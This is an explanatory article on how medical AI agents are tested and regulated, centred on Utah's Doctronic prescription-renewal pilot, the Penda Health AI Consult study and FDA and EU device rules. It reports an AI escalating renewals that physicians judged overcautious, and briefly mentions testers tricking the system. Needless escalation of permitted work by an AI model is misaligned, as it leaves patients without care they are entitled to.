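Developers most want to prevent severe hypoglycaemia, a fall in glucose so deep that the patient needs someone else's help. It is too rare to count in most trials, so researchers instead measure how long patients' glucose stays low. A 2019 international consensus recommends that most adults with diabetes spend less than 4% of the time (just under an hour a day) below 70 mg/dL and less than 1% (about 14 minutes a day) below 54 mg/dL.

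Both limits apply to an average, so someone can meet them despite one bad night. A person who spends three hours below 54 on one night and no time below it for the rest of the two weeks averages 0.9%, which is within the limit.

Trials give the measure reasonable but incomplete support. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) followed 168 people. Those with automated insulin delivery spent about 13 fewer minutes a day with glucose below 70 mg/dL than those with an ordinary pump and sensor. Nobody in either group had a severe low, so the trial could not show that spending less time below 70 prevents severe lows.

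In *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013) tested a simpler pump that stops insulin when the sensor detects low glucose. Among 247 people over three months, night-time lows were about a third less frequent with this feature, and all four severe events happened in the comparison group. If the feature did nothing, all four would fall in that group by chance about 7% of the time. The link between lows and severe events is more convincing than the link between hard braking and crashes, because glucose has to be low before it can be dangerously low, while a car can crash without braking hard first.

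Developers can test an insulin controller on a computer before they test it on people. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova in place of animal tests. It has 300 virtual adults, adolescents and children, each with equations for how meals and insulin change glucose. A team can give all of them a large meal with the wrong dose and see whose glucose falls too low. A controller that passes can move on to a human trial, which is still needed.

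The FDA also sets special controls, which are requirements for a particular type of device. The maker of a controller that works with different pumps and sensors must supply clinical data that represent the intended users. It must also show that treatment stays safe if the controller loses contact with the pump or sensor, and that the system records critical events.

Agents built on language models can also have limits agreed in advance, a safe state to fall back on and a complete log, but the simulator carries over to them much less well. An insulin controller chooses the amount of one drug, and its effect on glucose follows equations that researchers have checked against real patients. A language-model agent can say almost anything, and no equation describes how a frightened patient will respond.

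A developer can narrow that gap by restricting what the agent can do. Nolla Health, whose acne treatment app began a pilot in Utah in September 2026, says its system can select only from preapproved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Testers can check a short list of treatments much more thoroughly than an open conversation.

### From written cases to real patients

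| Stage | Violations it can reveal | Harm it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases | Wrong or missing actions | Potential harm, as graded by experts | Whether the agent asks for missing facts |
| Simulated patients | Unasked questions, failed handovers | Potential harm | How real patients talk and behave |
| Silent running | Broken rules on real records | Potential harm | How people respond to the agent |
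| Supervised use | Errors that clinicians correct | Harm that gets past the clinician | How the agent does alone |
| Randomised trial | Difference in error rates | Difference in patients' health | Very rare harms |
| Monitoring after release | Changes over time and between versions | Rare harms, if somebody looks for them | What would have happened without the agent |

NOHARM belongs to the first stage. In the third, silent running, the agent works on real cases while clinicians treat the patients without seeing its output, so its advice can't influence the decisions used to judge it. Silent running has the same weakness as replayed traffic, where the other cars can't react. If the agent would have asked about chest pain, the question never reaches the patient, and the record contains no answer.

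Supervised use makes the answers available again, but the results combine the agent's performance with the clinician's. Physicians who see the agent's recommendation before deciding may also lean towards it. Having some physicians decide before they see the recommendation would show how large this effect is.

In a trial of an advisory tool, the patient is often the wrong unit to randomise. Clinicians who learn from the AI's advice will apply what they learned to later patients, including those in the comparison group. Randomising clinicians or whole clinics avoids this but needs more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

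### AI Consult in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), from Penda Health and OpenAI, describes the largest early study of a language model in routine care. The study took place at Penda's primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check what clinicians entered in the record during a visit. It showed green for no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one, and the clinician made every decision.

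The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, with some clinicians using the tool and others working without it. Independent physicians then looked for errors in a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

Patients' own reports gave less clear evidence. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they did not feel better, a difference that chance could explain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a percentage point, a trial would need about 24,000 answers in each group, and more if patients of the same clinician have similar results.

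The study is good evidence that the tool improved what clinicians wrote and ordered, but weak evidence about its effect on patients' health. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whether or not the diagnosis was right, so better care may not show up in average outcomes. The study also tested GPT-4o only as a second reader of clinicians' work, so it cannot show what would happen if GPT-4o treated patients itself.

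### How Utah's pilot renews a prescription

Doctronic's pilot in Utah aims to remove the clinician from most decisions. The terms are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

A patient first proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The system then checks Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician. Otherwise it asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that were due. It must also pass the case to a physician when answers conflict, when symptoms suggest a problem with the drug, or when the case exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", for which the agreement gives no values.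 Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point.

The system may renew about 190 drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the exclusion is less complete than this suggests. The list in the agreement includes metformin as well as levothyroxine, and the same memorandum notes that kidney tests are relevant for patients on metformin.

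In its memorandum, the Office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full record. It recommended a softer rule, under which the company offers to retrieve the record or arrange a free telehealth visit, and notes the reason if the patient declines. A strict rule would shut out some people who have no regular doctor. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults don't have one. The Office also argued that other channels work with little information. Utah pharmacists, for example, can give an emergency refill based on their own records.

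Comparing Doctronic's renewals to a pharmacist's emergency supply is fair for a single refill, but an emergency supply covers a short gap, whereas Doctronic's patients may take the same drug for years. The memorandum itself says that a full record matters most in long-term illness. It also relies on a physician reviewing every renewal in the first phase. That argument will no longer apply once physicians stop reviewing every renewal, so the Office should decide the question again before any drug leaves the first phase.

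The memorandum proposed stricter safeguards for some drugs. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any "yes" would go to a physician. They would also need a physician's visit at about 90 days and current laboratory results on file. The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that flecainide has been removed, along with butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines.

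### When can the physician step back?

The agreement has three phases. Physicians were to review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescription went out, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. In the third phase, they were to check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state has since tightened the first phase. Each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own, and the Office must approve the move to the second phase.

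This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of allergy tablets are little evidence that an agent can safely renew blood thinners. But the sample is still small, since 250 cases without an error are consistent with a true error rate of up to 1.2%. The original list has more than 35 cardiovascular drugs, so if they form one group, the average drug would have only about seven renewals. Progress is also slow. Nonalgorithmic counted fewer than 600 completed renewals by the end of September 2026, so no more than two groups could have reached 250 by then.

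For the second phase, the agreement requires review of every renewal, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10%. If reviewers checked all of 1,000 renewals and found no severe errors, the upper limit on the severe error rate would be 0.3%. If they checked only 100 and found none, it would be 3%.

Results for the first five months came out in May. The table converts the published percentages to 1,000 requests.

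| AI's decision | Physician's view | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72%) | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew (72%) | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalate (28%) | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate (28%) | Thought it overcautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the AI's renewals. A second physician reviewed the disputed ones and often sided with the AI. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it raises the figure to 97%. But this method can only raise the figure, because the second physician did not review the renewals that the first had approved. Also having a second physician review a random sample of those would be a fairer test.

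The physicians also judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. The invented levothyroxine patient could pass that review, since her blood test was at another clinic and her answers might have sounded normal. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that reviewers asked for confirmatory laboratory results, among other things, so some of them noticed when results were missing.

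Disagreement between reviewers and the AI doesn't by itself show that the AI is worse than a physician. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, the Office says reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but the reviewers in the five-month results were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent evaluation.

The public has no published pass mark for judging whether 91% is good enough. Doctronic's agreement lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no number. Utah's agreement with Legion Health, for renewing psychiatric medicines, does set numbers. The Utah Department of Commerce says that Legion needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements and then nine. At 91%, Doctronic would have about 22 disagreements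 in its first 250 requests, and even the more generous 97% would fail. This comparison is rough because the two companies may define agreement differently. Still, fixing a number in advance makes it harder to explain away a poor result.

A high pass mark can also tempt a company to escalate every difficult case. The published share of overcautious escalations helps to expose that.

### Harm, benefit and the critics

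Early in the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents but said it lacked robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses when users tried to trick the system, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

The argument for the pilot is that it prevents harm. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the US are associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. Even if both figures are right, they don't show how many missed doses this service prevents, because many of its users might have obtained a refill anyway. The state could offer the service to a random half of eligible patients who are about to run out of medicine,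 and compare how many days each half goes without it. That would need far fewer people than a trial that counted deaths.

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension on April 20, 2026. They wrote that they had learned of it only after it went live, and that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions. The state declined the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that a physician was already reviewing every decision.

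That addresses the worry about patients in the first phase, but not the board's main objection, which is about what happens when the review stops. The American College of Physicians asked the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe and effective. This condition is reasonable, and Utah's phases could meet it if the independent evaluators report before the first group of medicines moves to the next phase.

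The board's description of a refill may make current practice sound more careful than it is. According to the memorandum, covering clinicians often approve requests from a queue with little individual review. Nobody has good national figures on how carefully they check, so the human benchmark is largely missing. Utah could create one by having the reviewers who check the AI's refills also check a sample of ordinary ones, without telling them which are which.

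Liability was another weak point. In its terms of service, Doctronic stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for the pilot. Its later guidance bars companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires insurance or self-insurance. Liability also affects measurement, because a company that pays for injuries has a reason to look for them.

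Utah has meanwhile moved to riskier tasks. Nolla's system issues first prescriptions for acne creams. A physician approves them beforehand for the first 100 patients, reviews them daily for the next 500, and then checks a weekly sample. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. A wrong acne cream usually does little harm, so the smaller first phase is easier to defend than it would be for a heart drug.

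### When is an agent a medical device?

Utah can waive only its own rules, and under federal law, software intended to diagnose or treat disease is generally a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians, if it doesn't analyse medical images and the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. On a plain reading, an agent that deals with patients and sends prescriptions without prior review falls outside that exemption. Nolla's system also uses photographs of the face, which makes the exemption even harder to claim.

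The FDA has not tested this reading on Utah's pilots. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises questions about whether it is a device, needs FDA review and had permission before it began. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene over the renewal programme. That lets the pilot continue, but the FDA could later change its position. Utah is considering longer-term models, including a licence for AI that would combine FDA evaluation with a state-monitored "digital residency".

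The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, which requires assessment by an outside body. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or death, so an agent that renews blood thinners would probably be in a high class. The EU's AI Act will add requirements for such devices, including human oversight and record-keeping, but these did not yet apply in December 2026.

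Device makers in both places commonly follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing risk. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. The standard doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so each maker sets its own limits in advance. The maker then identifies hazards, estimates the risk of each, compares it with those limits, reduces it where necessary and keeps checking after release.

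One way to estimate the probability of harm is to multiply the chance that a dangerous situation arises by the chance that it then injures someone. If one in 2,000 of an agent's renewals is for a drug that the patient's record rules out, and one in 50 of those renewals causes serious harm, the risk is one in 100,000 renewals. A hospital can measure the first number, the violation rate, fairly quickly. The second usually comes from what doctors know about the drug.

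ISO 14971 also ranks the ways to reduce a risk. The best is to eliminate the risk through design, as Utah did by removing flecainide. The second is a protective measure, such as a hard stop that sends any report of bleeding to a physician. A warning to the patient ranks last because people ignore warnings.

Approval covers the product the regulator reviewed, not any model the developer installs later. The FDA allows a predetermined change control plan, in which the developer describes future changes, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. The developer can then make those changes without a new application, but significant changes outside the plan need one. The plan suits small updates better than a new underlying model, whose behaviour may change in ways the plan did not foresee. In the EU, significant changes generally go back to the outside body that certified the product.

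In Utah, the Office's director can amend the safety protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division. Stanford professor Michelle Mello, quoted in TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool and the change gets less scrutiny than the original tool did. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases where reviewers found it overcautious.

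Per 1,000 requests, there were about 87 such cases and 193 that the AI was right to escalate. If the new settings approved half of the first group but also 5% of the second, the AI would approve about 43 more good renewals, along with 10 that a physician should have seen. The 91% agreement rate doesn't cover those 10, because the earlier version never approved them. Before any new prescription goes straight to a pharmacy, Doctronic could run the tuned version on past requests and have physicians review every decision that changed.
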